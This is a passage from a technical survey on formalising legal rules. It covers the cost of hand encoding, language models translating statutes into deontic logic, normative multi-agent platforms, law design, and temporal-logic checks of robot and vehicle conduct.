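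Cristani and colleagues measured how long encoding takes. They trained 30 people, mostly lawyers, and kept the 14 who completed a trial encoding accurately. Each then encoded seven extracts from the Italian criminal and private law codes. They needed about four seconds per character on average, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. The fastest rate was 54 minutes a page and the slowest was just under three hours. This fits Horner and colleagues' anecdotal figure of four to five pages a day. People who rated themselves as experts were only slightly faster.

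When the team ran test cases through the encodings, the average error rate was 6%, and most corrections were quick. Cristani and colleagues warn that this is probably an underestimate, because the same people encoded both the laws and the test cases. The selection of coders must have lowered the rate further.

One estimate is that encoding the text of the Italian Criminal Code would take 485 hours, and that finding, encoding and running test cases would bring the total to 2,813 hours. On these figures, checking an encoding takes almost five times as many hours as writing it.

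### Language models as coders

The main reason to try language models is that translating by hand is laborious. Horner and colleagues had several models translate 22 snippets from clauses 8.2.1(a) to (c) of the telecommunications code into DDL. The prompt contained step-by-step instructions and three worked examples.

One snippet says that a supplier may close a complaint only with the consumer's consent or after complying with clause 8.2.1(c), (d) or (e). With shortened names, a correct encoding is:

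```
c1:  complaint                      ⇒O ¬close
c2:  complaint, consent             ⇒P close
c3:  complaint, complied_8.2.1.c    ⇒P close
c4:  complaint, complied_8.2.1.d    ⇒P close
c5:  complaint, complied_8.2.1.e    ⇒P close

c2, c3, c4, c5 > c1
```

Horner and colleagues left priorities out of the task because the snippets rarely needed them. Without the last line, consent would still block the ban in c1, but the supplier would have only a weak permission to close the complaint.

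In one experiment, a model produced the permissions but replaced c1 with this rule:

```
¬consent, ¬complied_c, ¬complied_d, ¬complied_e   ⇒O ¬close
```

The two versions sound alike in English, but in DDL a negative condition needs proof. If the supplier's records don't mention consent, the rule with the negative condition doesn't apply, and nothing forbids closing the complaint. With c1, the ban holds until someone shows that an exception applies.

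Horner and colleagues scored each translation with six questions. The first is whether the rules cover everything in the snippet. The other five are whether each rule is valid in form, correct in meaning, right in its modality, right in its conditions, and clear and consistent in its atom names. After the first "no" for a rule, all remaining questions about that rule also count as "no". A rule's score is the share of the five questions it passes. A snippet's score is the average of its rules' scores, halved if the rules leave out anything in the snippet.

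This scoring can favour the wrong encoding. A model that writes c2 to c5 correctly but omits c1 gets 0.5. The version with the four negative conditions would get about 0.8, because it loses only two points for its last rule and one point for each of three unclear atom names. Yet when the records lack the relevant information, neither version forbids closing the complaint.

In a second evaluation, the team compared the models' rules with 52 rules written by experts. Precision is the share of a model's rules that match an expert rule in both conditions and conclusion. Recall is the share of expert rules that the model found. These were the best results:

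| Setting | Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One snippet at a time | o3 | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| All snippets at once | GPT-4o | 80.6% | 55.8% |
| All snippets at once | o4-mini | 76.6% | 69.2% |
| Fine-tuned on 44 other snippets | GPT-4o | 80.0% | 69.2% |

In the paper's text, the highest precision, 80.56%, is listed for fine-tuning (further training on examples), but in its results table that figure is for the run where GPT-4o received all the snippets at once. In that run, the model wrote only 36 rules and often combined points that needed separate rules. Fine-tuning gave the best balance of precision and recall.

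The models labelled every obligation, permission and prohibition correctly, while an earlier system based on hand-written language rules labelled 47 out of 49 correctly. The deontic part of the translation was therefore the easiest, and the models did less well at encoding conditions and at using the same atom for the same thing. The experts always wrote "resolvable15Days", but the models used several variants. The models also created atoms for compliance with clauses 8.2.1(c) to (e) but did not use them when encoding those clauses, so rules such as c3 could never apply.

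Some of the apparent errors were correct rules. The code requires a supplier to explain its internal priorities to consumers who complain about delays or ask for urgent treatment. The experts had encoded only the complaints about delays. Some models also encoded the requests for urgent treatment, and those rules counted as mistakes in the comparison.

### What newer models can do

GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini have since been superseded. Tests from 2026 use newer models, though on different texts and mostly with other formal languages.

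The best results are for tax forms. In *Law And Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) gave models US tax forms with their instructions and asked for a program with one function for each calculated box. They tested the programs on tax returns that accountants had prepared and the models had not seen. GPT-6's first program completed 95% of these returns without error. After the model corrected its code against a separate set of worked returns, the program completed all the test returns correctly. When GPT-6 filled in returns itself, with web search, it got 66% right. Ordinary debugging raised the share of returns that Claude Opus 5.5's program completed correctly from 52.5% to 95%.

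The one-function-per-box design is a form of isomorphism, and it let Han and colleagues tell a model which box was wrong. With this feedback, the older GPT-5.5 reached 95%, compared with 37.5% for ordinary debugging. But Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 all did better with ordinary debugging.

A tax form is closer to the Nationality Act than to R1 to R3 because it defines a result. Its instructions are written for ordinary taxpayers and leave little to interpret, and its worked examples give the correct number for every box. Most statutes have no such examples, so translation errors are harder to find. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a small trial in which a model translated four set statements into code. The researchers accepted three as correct and discovered only while writing the paper that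 all three were wrong. One contained a check that was always true. Another, about a satellite, measured distance along the ground and ignored altitude.

Several teams have therefore built checks into the process. *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) translates 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules into logic and back, then repairs the stage where the meaning changed. This method would miss a misreading that survives the round trip. *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification* (2026) uses a panel of models and human reviewers to check encodings of the EU's data protection regulation. According to Vernie and Grabmair, most failures in that project came from choices about how abstract to be, and few came from faulty logic. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) compares generated models of a Dutch planning law with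 hand-made ones that citizens and businesses already use.

Vernie and Grabmair need no reference encoding. They had nine frontier models encode ten provisions of EU law and compared the results by the cases they decide, much as the reviewer of the copyright experiment had wanted. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model matches the parts of the encodings that stand for the same legal concept.
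2. For each pair of encodings, a SAT solver, which searches for true/false values that satisfy a formula, finds every combination of facts on which the two disagree.
3. The program reduces these to minimal patterns, leaving out facts that make no difference.
4. A language model turns selected patterns into short stories for a lawyer to judge.

One encoding of R1 might treat a robot as in breach if it is inside and has no permit now, and another if it is inside and had no permit when it entered. The solver would return two patterns on which the encodings disagree. In one, the robot's permit has expired since it entered. In the other, the robot entered without a permit and obtained one later. The council could decide both cases without reading any logic.

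Encodings with very similar structures still disagreed on many cases, so a reviewer can't judge them by how alike they look. The clearest split was over whether Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to sort people by race for law enforcement. Half of the models' encodings treated it as prohibited and half did not, and legal commentators disagree about the same point. The method can't detect an error that all the encodings share. It also depends on the matching in the first step, which Vernie and Grabmair could test for consistency but not for correctness.

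### Whose interpretation?

The even split on Article 5 raises an objection to encoding law at all. Every encoding is an interpretation, and in many legal systems only the courts can give an authoritative one. Horner and colleagues add that courts do so only for provisions that matter in a dispute before them. No one can therefore produce a fully authoritative encoding of a whole statute to measure others against. In Australia, a coder can't ask the federal courts how to interpret a provision, because the constitution doesn't allow them to give advice in advance. Witt and colleagues aim instead for what they call legal alignment. The coder reads each provision in light of its context and purpose, encodes it, and tests the result against decided cases.

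*ICAIL 2021* rejects the premise. Officials and citizens apply most laws long before any court has interpreted them, and courts exist to settle disagreements about what laws mean. It holds that an interpretation is authoritative because people agree on it, "and nothing more". This is right about everyday practice but goes too far, because a robot manufacturer and its lawyers can agree on a reading of R1 and still lose in court.

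A better reply is that an explicit encoding exposes a choice that someone would have made anyway. An official applying section 40 also has to decide whether "research or study" is one category or two, but may leave no record of the decision. The coder's single atom records that choice, and a copyright lawyer who saw it could object that an Australian court has considered the two words separately.

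Translating legal text into formal rules only works if someone with legal knowledge reviews the encoding. Australia's "robodebt" scheme automated the recovery of welfare overpayments using a system with legal errors built in. It raised hundreds of thousands of wrongful debts, and the resulting class action settled for more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

The copyright coders marked vague terms with an asterisk and a note that a person must interpret them. A program that advises a lawyer can leave that interpretation to the lawyer, but a robot in the square has to act before anyone can rule on what a term means. Its makers can sometimes avoid the problem by choosing conduct that is lawful under every plausible reading. For example, a robot that enters with a permit and leaves before the permit expires complies with R1 whether the rule covers entering the square or being in it.

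## Placing norms in a system of several agents

Once the ordinance is in a formal language, someone has to decide where in the system its rules will take effect. A gate at the edge of the square, a camera that reports offenders or the planning software inside each robot could apply R1. The system also includes several firms that run robots, council officers who approve them and stallholders who work around them. Researchers on normative multi-agent systems have built tools for all these cases. Some of these tools use deontic logic, and others only borrow its vocabulary.

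### Regimentation and enforcement

Regimenting a norm means making it impossible to violate, while enforcing it means leaving violations possible and responding to them. The council could regiment R1 by making every robot send its movement commands through a town server that blocks unlawful entry. It could enforce R1 by installing cameras and fining the operators of robots it catches.

Regimentation works best when everything the agents do passes through a component that the designer controls. *Computational Models for Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Bassiliades and colleagues, 2013) describes several platforms with such a component. The platforms' designers cannot assume anything about how agents written by other people work internally, so the component monitors messages and actions from outside and can block them. In an electronic auction, every bid is a message, and the auction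 software can reject a bid made out of turn.

A robot in the street can get past the town server because its own computer controls its wheels, and its operator may never have connected it to the server. Once the robot is in the square, a server that only controls entry cannot make it leave. Regimentation also fails when breaking the rule would be right. For example, a robot cannot swerve into the square to avoid a child if the server blocks the command.

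Enforcement depends on detection and on the size of the sanction. Suppose that crossing the square saves an operator €2 per delivery and the cameras catch one crossing in ten. An operator who cares only about money will keep crossing unless the fine is more than €20. The 2013 volume by Andrighetto and colleagues adds that agents may find ways to block a sanction, and that fines can increase violations because they destroy the moral incentive to comply. A robot has no such incentive, but the firm that programs it may start to treat the fine as a price for crossing, and the fine cannot undo any injury that a crossing causes.

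The choice also depends on how open the system is. Boella and colleagues summarise a study by Davidsson and Johansson, which concluded that the more open an artificial society is, the more it has to rely on the agents' owners and designers for compliance. In a closed society, the environment's designers can have more control. A firm could therefore regiment R1 inside its own depot. A public square, with robots from any manufacturer, needs both enforcement and robots that take the rules into account themselves.

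By Jones and Sergot's criterion, R1 calls for deontic logic if it is enforced, because the system then has to respond to a robot that is inside but ought to be outside. If R1 is fully regimented, no agent can violate it, so deontic logic is not needed.

### Electronic institutions and organisational platforms

Designers use ISLANDER, one of the earliest tools in the field, to draw an electronic institution on screen. They define roles, such as buyer and seller, and scenes, which specify what each role can, may or must do at each point. A second program, AMELI, then runs the institution. According to Alechina and colleagues, the institution's norms concern only acts of communication, and agents can never violate them. AMELI therefore lets permitted messages through and blocks forbidden ones.

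S-MOISE+ runs organisations written in the modelling language MOISE+, which describes their structural, functional and deontic dimensions. Agents can change a running organisation as long as the change respects its constraints. S-MOISE+ regiments its norms too. A later version, ORG4MAS, leaves enforcement to a reputation mechanism, but Alechina and colleagues find it unclear how reputation serves as a sanction there. They also point out that MOISE+ is the only design framework in their comparison with no logical or mathematical formalism behind it, so nobody can prove anything about the norms written in it. Its deontic dimension seems to be a set of labels that the software can use to look up what a role must do, without rules of inference to determine what follows from that.

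OperA attaches norms to roles, so whoever takes on the role of council officer takes on its duties. It represents the organisation's goals as landmarks, which are states the organisation has to reach. Because OperA is based on first-order logic, a designer can ask whether the organisation can still reach its goals if some agents break the norms. For instance, the council could ask whether the market can open on time if one firm's robots ignore R1. This question does not arise in AMELI, where agents cannot break norms.

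When an event occurs, InstAL first determines what it counts as in the institution, and then which facts begin or cease to hold as a result. In the ordinance, an officer's click on "approve" would count as granting a permit, which would create a permission to enter. Entering without a permit would count as a violation and oblige the robot to sound its siren. InstAL translates these rules into answer-set programming, which Hatschka and colleagues also used for their norms. A companion tool revises a faulty set of norms until it gives the outcomes the designer wants in sample cases.

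The programming language 2OPL lets a programmer choose for each norm whether to regiment it or to attach a sanction. Its interpreter repeatedly monitors the agents' actions, works out their effects, and applies the norms and sanctions. Unlike AMELI and S-MOISE+, 2OPL has a complete operational semantics, a mathematical account of every step a program can take, including enforcement. A programmer can therefore verify what happens both before and after a breach.

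These systems vary a good deal in how much they infer about norms. The table sorts them based on Alechina and colleagues' descriptions and adds DR-DEVICE-M, a reasoning engine for defeasible deontic logic (DDL).

| System | Can agents break a norm? | What it works out about norms |
|---|---|---|
| ISLANDER and AMELI | No | Whether to let a message through |
| S-MOISE+ | No | What the specification assigns to a role |
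| OperA | Yes | At design time, whether the organisation can succeed despite breaches |
| InstAL | Yes | Which institutional facts and violations follow from an event |
| 2OPL | Yes, unless the programmer regiments the norm | Which norms and sanctions apply now |
| DR-DEVICE-M | Yes | Which obligations and permissions follow from rules with exceptions |

InstAL and 2OPL perform something like factual detachment, since they derive a consequence that holds now from a general norm and an event. Only DR-DEVICE-M reasons with a deontic logic in the full sense, and it is not a platform. Alechina and colleagues say that engines like it cannot provide a whole programming environment for agents, but can serve as the part that reasons about norms.

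The choice of platform can also determine how a rule is interpreted. Norms in OperA and MOISE+ describe the state of the system, such as "no robot is in the square", while norms in ISLANDER and InstAL describe actions, such as "no robot enters". In 2013, Alechina and colleagues knew of no system that could express both. If a council's supplier used InstAL, R1 would forbid robots from entering the square, but not from being in it.

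### Obligations inside the agent

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) places obligations inside the agent, alongside its beliefs, intentions and desires, whereas platforms act on agents from outside. Each of the four components is a list of "if … then" rules. The agent starts with a set of its observations. A rule applies if its condition is in the set and the negation of its conclusion is not. The agent repeatedly adds the conclusion of the highest-ranked applicable rule to the set, until no rule adds anything new. The final set determines what the agent plans for.

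The ranking of the components defines the type of agent. Of the 24 possible orders, Broersen and colleagues keep only the six in which beliefs come first, because an agent that lets desires or obligations override its beliefs is engaging in wishful thinking. An agent is "social" if its obligations outrank its desires and "selfish" if the order is reversed.

Take a robot without a permit that is running late and would like to cut across the square:

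```
B1:  in     =>  reported    (it expects cameras to report it)
O1:         =>  ¬in         (R1)
O2:  ¬in    =>  ¬siren      (R2)
O3:  in     =>  siren       (R3, leaving aside the duty to leave)
D1:  late   =>  in          (the shortcut)
```

The two orderings lead to different results:

| Step | Obligations before desires | Desires before obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Start | late | late |
| First conclusion | ¬in, by O1 | in, by D1 |
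| Next | ¬siren, by O2 | reported, by B1 |
| Next | – | siren, by O3 |
| Blocked | D1 | O1 |

The social robot stays outside and keeps quiet. The selfish robot enters, but then sounds its siren as R3 requires, because none of its desires conflicts with doing so. BOID thus handles the contrary-to-duty rule correctly, without the contradiction that standard deontic logic produces. But the drowning problem recurs, because the selfish robot's final set does not contain the duty to stay out. The duty is also missing for a social robot that someone has pushed into the square, because its observation that it is inside blocks O1.

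The label "social" also does not guarantee that an agent meets its obligations. Suppose the robot committed itself to the shortcut yesterday, so that D1 is now an intention. The robot enters the square if it ranks beliefs first, then intentions, obligations and desires, an ordering that Broersen and colleagues class as social. Their human example is someone who intends to go to the cinema but ought to visit their mother, and who goes to the cinema unless they reconsider. A robot that has to obey the law must rank obligations above both intentions and desires, as only two of the six orderings do.

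The selfish robot also works out too late that the cameras will report it, after D1 has settled that it will enter. Broersen and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty using an example from Frank Dignum and others. Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, and cannot do both. If he decides against Bob's task, he has to tell Bob. The task may be trivial, but failing to tell Bob would make Al look unreliable. Al should consider this before choosing, and he would miss it if he compared only the two promises. The full version of BOID therefore builds several complete sets of consequences, and a separate component selects one.

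In *BIO Logical Agents*, Governatori and Rotolo (2007) rebuilt the BOID architecture in defeasible logic. They found that an agent whose obligations prevail over its intentions either needs more complex computations or has philosophical drawbacks. This is awkward because a legislator would want that type of agent. Researchers have nevertheless used BIO as a basis for robot agents. In *BOID*, Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) extended the original architecture as part of an effort to build agents that make explicit why they adopt and rank their goals.

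A fixed ordering does not reflect what is at stake. A robot that ranks all obligations above all desires will give up an urgent delivery to comply with a trivial rule. N-2APL, an agent programming language that can work with 2OPL, lets agents weigh norms against goals. Such an agent breaks a norm and accepts the sanction if that is in its overall interest, for example when complying would prevent it from achieving an important goal. This is more flexible, but it makes compliance depend on whether the council has set the fine correctly.

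Weighing can also take too long. At the 2012 Dagstuhl seminar, whose report Andrighetto and colleagues edited, Natasha Alechina argued that agents need a computationally feasible way to reason about norms. In her view, this rules out searching for the schedule that minimises sanctions or maximises utility, because the search takes exponential time. N-2APL agents instead settle for a set of plans that achieves their most important goals and obligations on time and respects their most important prohibitions.

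### "Counts as" and institutional power

The robot needs an act by a council officer to get a permit, because its own rules cannot give it one. Rule R5 gives that act its effect. In 1996, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot proposed a logic for rules of this kind. In their logic, EᵢA means "i brings it about that A", A ⇒ₛ B means "in institution s, A counts as B", and DₛB means that B holds officially in s. If A ⇒ₛ B and A are both true, then DₛB follows.

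Let o be the officer, t the town, a "the robot has an approval" and p "the robot has a permit". R5 then works as follows:

1. Eₒa ⇒ₜ Eₒp (R5: in this town, the officer's approving counts as her granting a permit)
2. Eₒa (the officer approves the robot)
3. DₜEₒp (from 1 and 2)
4. Dₜp (because whatever someone brings about is the case)

Line 1 expresses the officer's power but not whether she may use it, so a builder can add O¬Eₒa to represent an instruction from her superiors not to approve this robot. If she approves it anyway, lines 3 and 4 still follow, but she is in breach of the instruction. If a passer-by approves the robot, lines 3 and 4 do not follow, because the town has no version of line 1 for passers-by. The subscript t limits the rule to this town, so approval here does not count as a permit in the next one.

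The DDL encoding of R5, in which "approved" yields "permit", gives the robot the same answer with much less notation. But it does not record who approved or on whose behalf, and a dispute over a permit would probably be about those facts.

Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, distinguish "counts as" from "causes". For example, when an officer presses a button, she causes a message to reach the town's register, and because of her role the message counts as granting a permit. The two links can fail separately. No message arrives if the network is down, whereas if the council has suspended the officer, the message arrives but does not grant a permit.

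Software can also represent a power without using logic. powerJava, an extension of the programming language Java, defines roles inside an institution and represents each role's powers as methods, which are procedures that whoever plays the role can call. An officer, for example, would have an "approve" method. This is convenient, but a method call only succeeds or fails, so the program needs a separate record to show that a valid approval was forbidden. InstAL is closer to the logic. The step that determines what an event counts as draws on Jones and Sergot's account, and this is probably the clearest case of deontic logicians' work being used in a tool for building institutions.

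A robot also needs a way to find out official facts, such as whether a permit has been granted. Its camera can detect a closed gate but not a permit, so the robot has to consult the register. If the register is out of date, the robot can break the law even when its reasoning is correct.

### Designing the norms

So far the council has written the rules and the designers have applied them. In 1995, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz asked how to find good laws for groups of artificial agents, such as traffic laws for mobile robots, that a designer would fix before the system starts. They called a law useful if it lets agents coexist without getting in each other's way. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions but would not be useful, because the robots could not do their work. Deciding whether a useful law exists is NP-complete.

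Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, look for laws that ban as little as possible. In their example, three factories each have to dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three dump on the same day. Write a1 for "factory a dumps on day 1", and so on. A law is a set of banned actions, and they call it useful if nothing bad can happen when everyone obeys it:

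- Banning a1, a2, b2, b3, c1 and c3 leaves each factory a day of its own. This is useful but stricter than necessary.
- Banning a1, b2 and c3 is also useful, and leaves each factory two days. Lifting any one of these bans would put the fish at risk.

The second law works because it contains at least one action from every fatal combination: a1, b1 and c1; a2, b2 and c2; and a3, b3 and c3. Shi and Naumov prove that finding the smallest useful law is equivalent to a well-known problem about hypergraphs, which are graphs whose edges can join more than two points. The actions are the points, the fatal combinations are the edges, and the task is to choose the fewest points that include at least one from every edge.

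The problem is NP-hard, but fast approximation methods for hypergraphs now apply to laws. With n agents, these methods find a law with at most n times as many bans as the best one. Doing appreciably better is also NP-hard, if a widely used conjecture in complexity theory is true. The guarantee is weak because, for three factories, it allows nine bans where three would do, and nine bans would forbid all dumping. Shi and Naumov therefore start from a useful law that already leaves each agent something to do, such as the one with six bans, and only remove bans from it.

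They also study a more permissive kind of law, which they call gap-free. If a1 is the only banned action, the fish can still die without anyone breaking the law, because all three factories may dump on day 2. But factories b and c each had a safe choice, because either could have dumped on day 1, when a was not allowed to. So whenever the fish die, somebody either broke the law or could have prevented the deaths by acting alone. Such a law leaves the factories free to negotiate, but it assigns moral rather than legal responsibility. A court could not fine b for dumping on day 2 unless the law also required b to take the safe choice.

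These laws contain only prohibitions. Anything they do not forbid is allowed, so the only permissions are weak permissions, and the laws have no counterpart to R3 or R4.

The temporal logic of normative systems that Thomas Ågotnes and others published in 2009 keeps more of deontic logic. Their model contains every step the system can take from one state to the next, and a normative system marks some of these steps as forbidden without removing them. Something is obligatory if it holds in every future that contains no forbidden step, and permitted if it holds in at least one such future. This closely resembles standard deontic logic, with lawful futures in place of ideal worlds, but it handles violations better because the futures start from the present state. A robot that is already in the square still has lawful futures, such as those in which it leaves.

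Most work on social laws enforces them by removing the forbidden actions. *I Would If I Could* (Galimullin, Grosinger and Mittelmann, 2026) introduces a logic for granting actions as well as revoking them, and for checking what groups of agents can then bring about. In its example, two robots carry an oxygen tank to a man called Bob. His room, a salon and a balcony form a circle, and the tank moves only if both robots push in the same direction. One robot lacks the action "right", so the tank can get from the salon to Bob's room only by crossing the balcony, which is too warm for it. The designer grants that robot "right" and revokes the other robot's "left" everywhere except in Bob's room. The tank then cannot reach the balcony before it reaches Bob, whatever the robots do, but it may never reach him, because they can still push in different directions.

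The same kind of check, applied to a regimented R1, would show whether the robot can still end up in the square after the designer has revoked "enter", for example because a passer-by can push it there. In this logic, however, an agent keeps all its actions if revoking them would leave it with none, so a ban can lapse for a robot that has no other action available.

Checking a given law in this logic takes polynomial time. Finding a change of limited size that achieves a goal is NP-complete, as is Shoham and Tennenholtz's problem. Complexity rises further in richer settings, and Shi and Naumov report that some design problems take more than exponential time.

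Designers can also have the system search for norms while it is running. The volume by Andrighetto and colleagues describes an algorithm that monitors the agents, suggests a norm when it detects a pattern, and lets the agents vote on it. If agents often break a norm, the system can propose a vote on dropping it. This could work for conventions, such as which side of an aisle robots use. It is unsuitable for R1, because operators could abolish the rule by ignoring it and because only the council has the power to amend its ordinance.

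### Two assessments of deontic logic

Boella and colleagues argued in 2006 that norms need a general theory, such as deontic logic, because a set of constraints written for one application does not explain how to handle violations, permissions or changes to the norms. Alechina and colleagues make a similar point about drafting. Someone who writes traffic rules may want to know whether they ever require a driver both to give way and not to, or whether the speed limit accidentally leaves out motorcycles. A program can check this only if the obligations in the rules have a precise meaning. It also needs more than the ordinary definition of consistency, because it is unclear whether a rule that forbids crossing a red light conflicts with one that forbids it but allows a driver to make up for it by paying a fine.

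The existing tools only partly support this argument. The contract language CL has deontic operators, including some for contrary-to-duty obligations, and a program that looks for conflicts. But it is hard to write a rule in CL about borrowing and returning several books. Its rival FL mostly avoids deontic operators and expresses norms in linear temporal logic, a logic of sequences of states, so that it can use software checkers that engineers have improved over decades. Alechina and colleagues add that developers had tried all such tools only on small cases.

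Others have stressed what deontic logic leaves out. Boella and colleagues cite a 1999 complaint by Conte, Falcone and Sartor that deontic logic and legal theory had no model uniting the various social and normative concepts. Researchers on agents also asked, for example, how an agent acquires a norm and how it can break one. At the 2012 seminar, Max Knobbout said that formal languages for norms generally do not explain what incentive agents have to comply. He added that game theory deals with incentives but does not explain where the agents' preferences come from. Even the deontic logicians Pigozzi and van der Torre call it an obvious limitation that the traditional logic represents obligations but not the norms that produce them.

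The criticism is fair to standard deontic logic but less so to its successors. Pigozzi and van der Torre, for example, adapt input/output logic to several agents by letting each agent assume that it will keep its own norms, but not that others will keep theirs. Suppose a robot in the square must sound its siren, stallholders who hear a siren must clear the exit, and once they have cleared it they must keep it clear. While the siren is silent, the stallholders have no duty, even though the robot ought to sound it. Once it sounds, they have both duties.

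Sanctions are harder to include, because a logic can derive that a fine is due but not whether it will deter anyone. That depends on how likely a violation is to be detected and how profitable it is. Jan Broersen, one of the designers of BOID, told the 2012 seminar that deontic logic is special because it has to model so much else, including time, action and agents. On that view, the platforms and the logics addressed parts of the same problem.

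Frank Dignum asked the seminar whether systems with explicit norms are any better than systems without them, and said that the field should give outsiders a precise answer. He thought the behavior of systems with explicit norms would be hard to predict as long as there was no standard way of implementing norms. He also doubted that anyone could build a "norm module" to add to an existing system, which is what a manufacturer with a finished robot would want.

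## Checking the conduct of vehicles and robots

A manufacturer can record what a finished robot does and compare the record with the rules, even if no norm module is available to build into the robot. Regulators need to make the same comparison before they allow a driverless car on the road and after it breaks a traffic law. The comparison has to cover the whole record, because a robot that is now outside a square it must not enter may have driven through it a minute ago.

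### Obligations over time

An obligation comes into force and later lapses. In *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, Governatori (2014) distinguishes two types. A maintenance obligation requires something to hold at every moment while the obligation is in force, and an achievement obligation requires it to hold at least once in that time. There are also punctual obligations, which are in force for a single moment.

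Under R3, a robot inside without a permit has a maintenance obligation to keep its siren on, so one second of silence is a breach. It also has an achievement obligation to leave, which it only has to do once. If the council required robots to transmit their permit number as they cross the line, that would be a punctual obligation.

An achievement obligation needs a deadline, and R3 doesn't set one. A robot that has sat in the square for a week may still leave tomorrow, so nobody can show that it has broken the duty to leave. The council could add "within two minutes", but it should then state whether a robot that misses the deadline still has to leave.

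Linear temporal logic (LTL) can express these patterns. Its formulas describe a run, which is a sequence of states:

- Gp: p holds now and in every later state.
- Fp: p holds now or in some later state.
- Xp: p holds in the next state.
- p U q: q holds at some point, and p holds until then.

Leaving closures aside, the two duties in R3 become:

```
siren:  G((in ∧ ¬permit) → siren)
leave:  G((in ∧ ¬permit) → F ¬in)
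```

Metric temporal logic adds time limits to the operators, so someone encoding a rule could replace F with "within 120 seconds". If R1 is about being in the square, the formula F(in ∧ ¬permit) is true of exactly those runs in which a robot breaks R1. Such a formula is a violation specification, and engineers can also use it to penalise an agent during training.

An agent can also violate a norm during a run and later compensate for it. Governatori counts such a run as legal but less than ideal if the law accepts the compensation. R3 provides no such compensation for a breach of R1.

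### Governatori's case against LTL

Many researchers on software agents and business processes had written norms as formulas in linear temporal logic (LTL) and counted a run as compliant if it satisfied all of them. Governatori objects that this confuses what ought to happen with what will happen. If "p is forbidden" is written as G¬p, it means that p never happens. "p is forbidden, and p happens" is then a contradiction, so a duty that arises only when the prohibition is violated can never take effect.

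His counterexample is a fictional Privacy Act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

1. Nobody may collect personal information without a court order.
2. Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it is a defence.
3. Nobody may collect medical information unless they are permitted to collect personal information.

A company without a court order collects personal and medical information, then destroys the personal information unread. Section 2 excuses collecting the personal information. But the company never had permission to collect it, so it broke section 3 by collecting the medical information. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges, and all agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal.

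To avoid the contradiction, he introduces a temporal version of the operator ⊗, which defeasible deontic logic (DDL) uses for compensation. Here "¬personal ⊗ destroy" is true if the company never collects personal information, or if it collects some and destroys it then or later. The Act becomes:

```
N1:  ¬order → (¬personal ⊗ destroy)
N2:  order → F personal
N3:  G ¬personal → G ¬medical
N4:  F personal → F medical
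```

The company's run satisfies all four formulas. N1 holds because the company destroyed the personal information, and N2 holds because there was no court order. N3 holds because it restricts only those who never collect personal information, and this company collected some. N4 holds because the company collected both kinds of information. By the usual test, the company has complied with the Act.

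The weak point is using F ("eventually") for permission, since "you may collect" does not mean "you will collect at some point". Governatori accepts this objection but sees no better option. If a prohibition is G¬p ("always not p") and a permission is the absence of a prohibition, then a permission has to be Fp. The alternative is to have no permissions in LTL, but section 3 depends on a permission.

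He adds that the paradox arises in standard deontic logic as well as in LTL. In standard deontic logic, an act is permitted if it occurs in at least one ideal world. If a compensated violation leads to a world that counts as legal, the violation itself therefore counts as permitted.

### What LTL can still do

Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, reply that the example only defeats a bad translation. They don't look for a formula that means "forbidden" or "permitted". They write formulas that sort runs into three classes:

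```
Fully compliant:  G(¬order → (¬personal ∧ ¬medical))

Compensated:      F(¬order ∧ personal)
                  ∧ G((¬order ∧ personal) → F destroy)
                  ∧ G(¬order → ¬medical)

Violating:        F(¬order ∧ (medical ∨ (personal ∧ ¬F destroy)))
```

Every possible run falls into exactly one class. The company's run is correctly classed as a violation because the company collected medical information without a court order.

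The formulas are still approximate. A company that has kept illegal data for ten years could still destroy it, so a program monitoring the company can't report a breach. Alechina and colleagues note that a real law would probably set a time limit, and that "not read until destroyed" would capture the defence better than "destroyed".

This reply succeeds, but only on a logical point that Governatori had already conceded. He wrote that his example shows only that one formalisation fails, and that someone could always write formulas that pick out the lawful runs. He objected that people would first have to work out which norms apply when, which is the reasoning he wanted the logic to do.

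The formulas above bear him out. Section 3 makes the ban on medical information depend on a permission, but the formulas mention only the court order, because their authors had worked out that an order is the only source of that permission. Suppose Parliament amends section 1 so that a person's consent also permits collection. Someone must then revise all three formulas, including the parts about medical information. In DDL, section 3 can refer to the permission directly:

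```
s1a:                ⇒O ¬personal ⊗ destroy
s1b:  order         ⇒P personal
s3a:                ⇒O ¬medical
s3b:  P personal    ⇒P medical

s1b > s1a,  s3b > s3a
```

The amendment adds one rule, "consent ⇒P personal", and one priority, and leaves section 3 unchanged. For the company in the example, DDL can't prove P personal, so the ban on medical information still applies.

The two logics can therefore be combined, with DDL used first because it is better for deriving the duties from the text. LTL is better for describing the runs that breach those duties and also has mature checking software, so it can be used second.

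### Traffic rules in two logics

Traffic law is a harder test for both approaches, because drivers have to apply it within seconds and much of it depends on the order of events. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll, 2020) puts German rules for dual carriageways into LTL and evaluates them on a public dataset. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues) takes its motorway rules from the German road traffic regulations, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic and court decisions, because national traffic law alone does not settle the details. *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff) covers junctions with traffic lights, with signs and with neither, and evaluates the formulas on recordings of real traffic.

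Temporal logic is most useful for rules that involve a reaction time. When another car cuts in ahead, the driver behind loses the safe distance through no fault of their own and needs time to restore it. With a limit of, say, three seconds, such a rule would read:

```
G(cut_in → F≤3s safe_distance)
```

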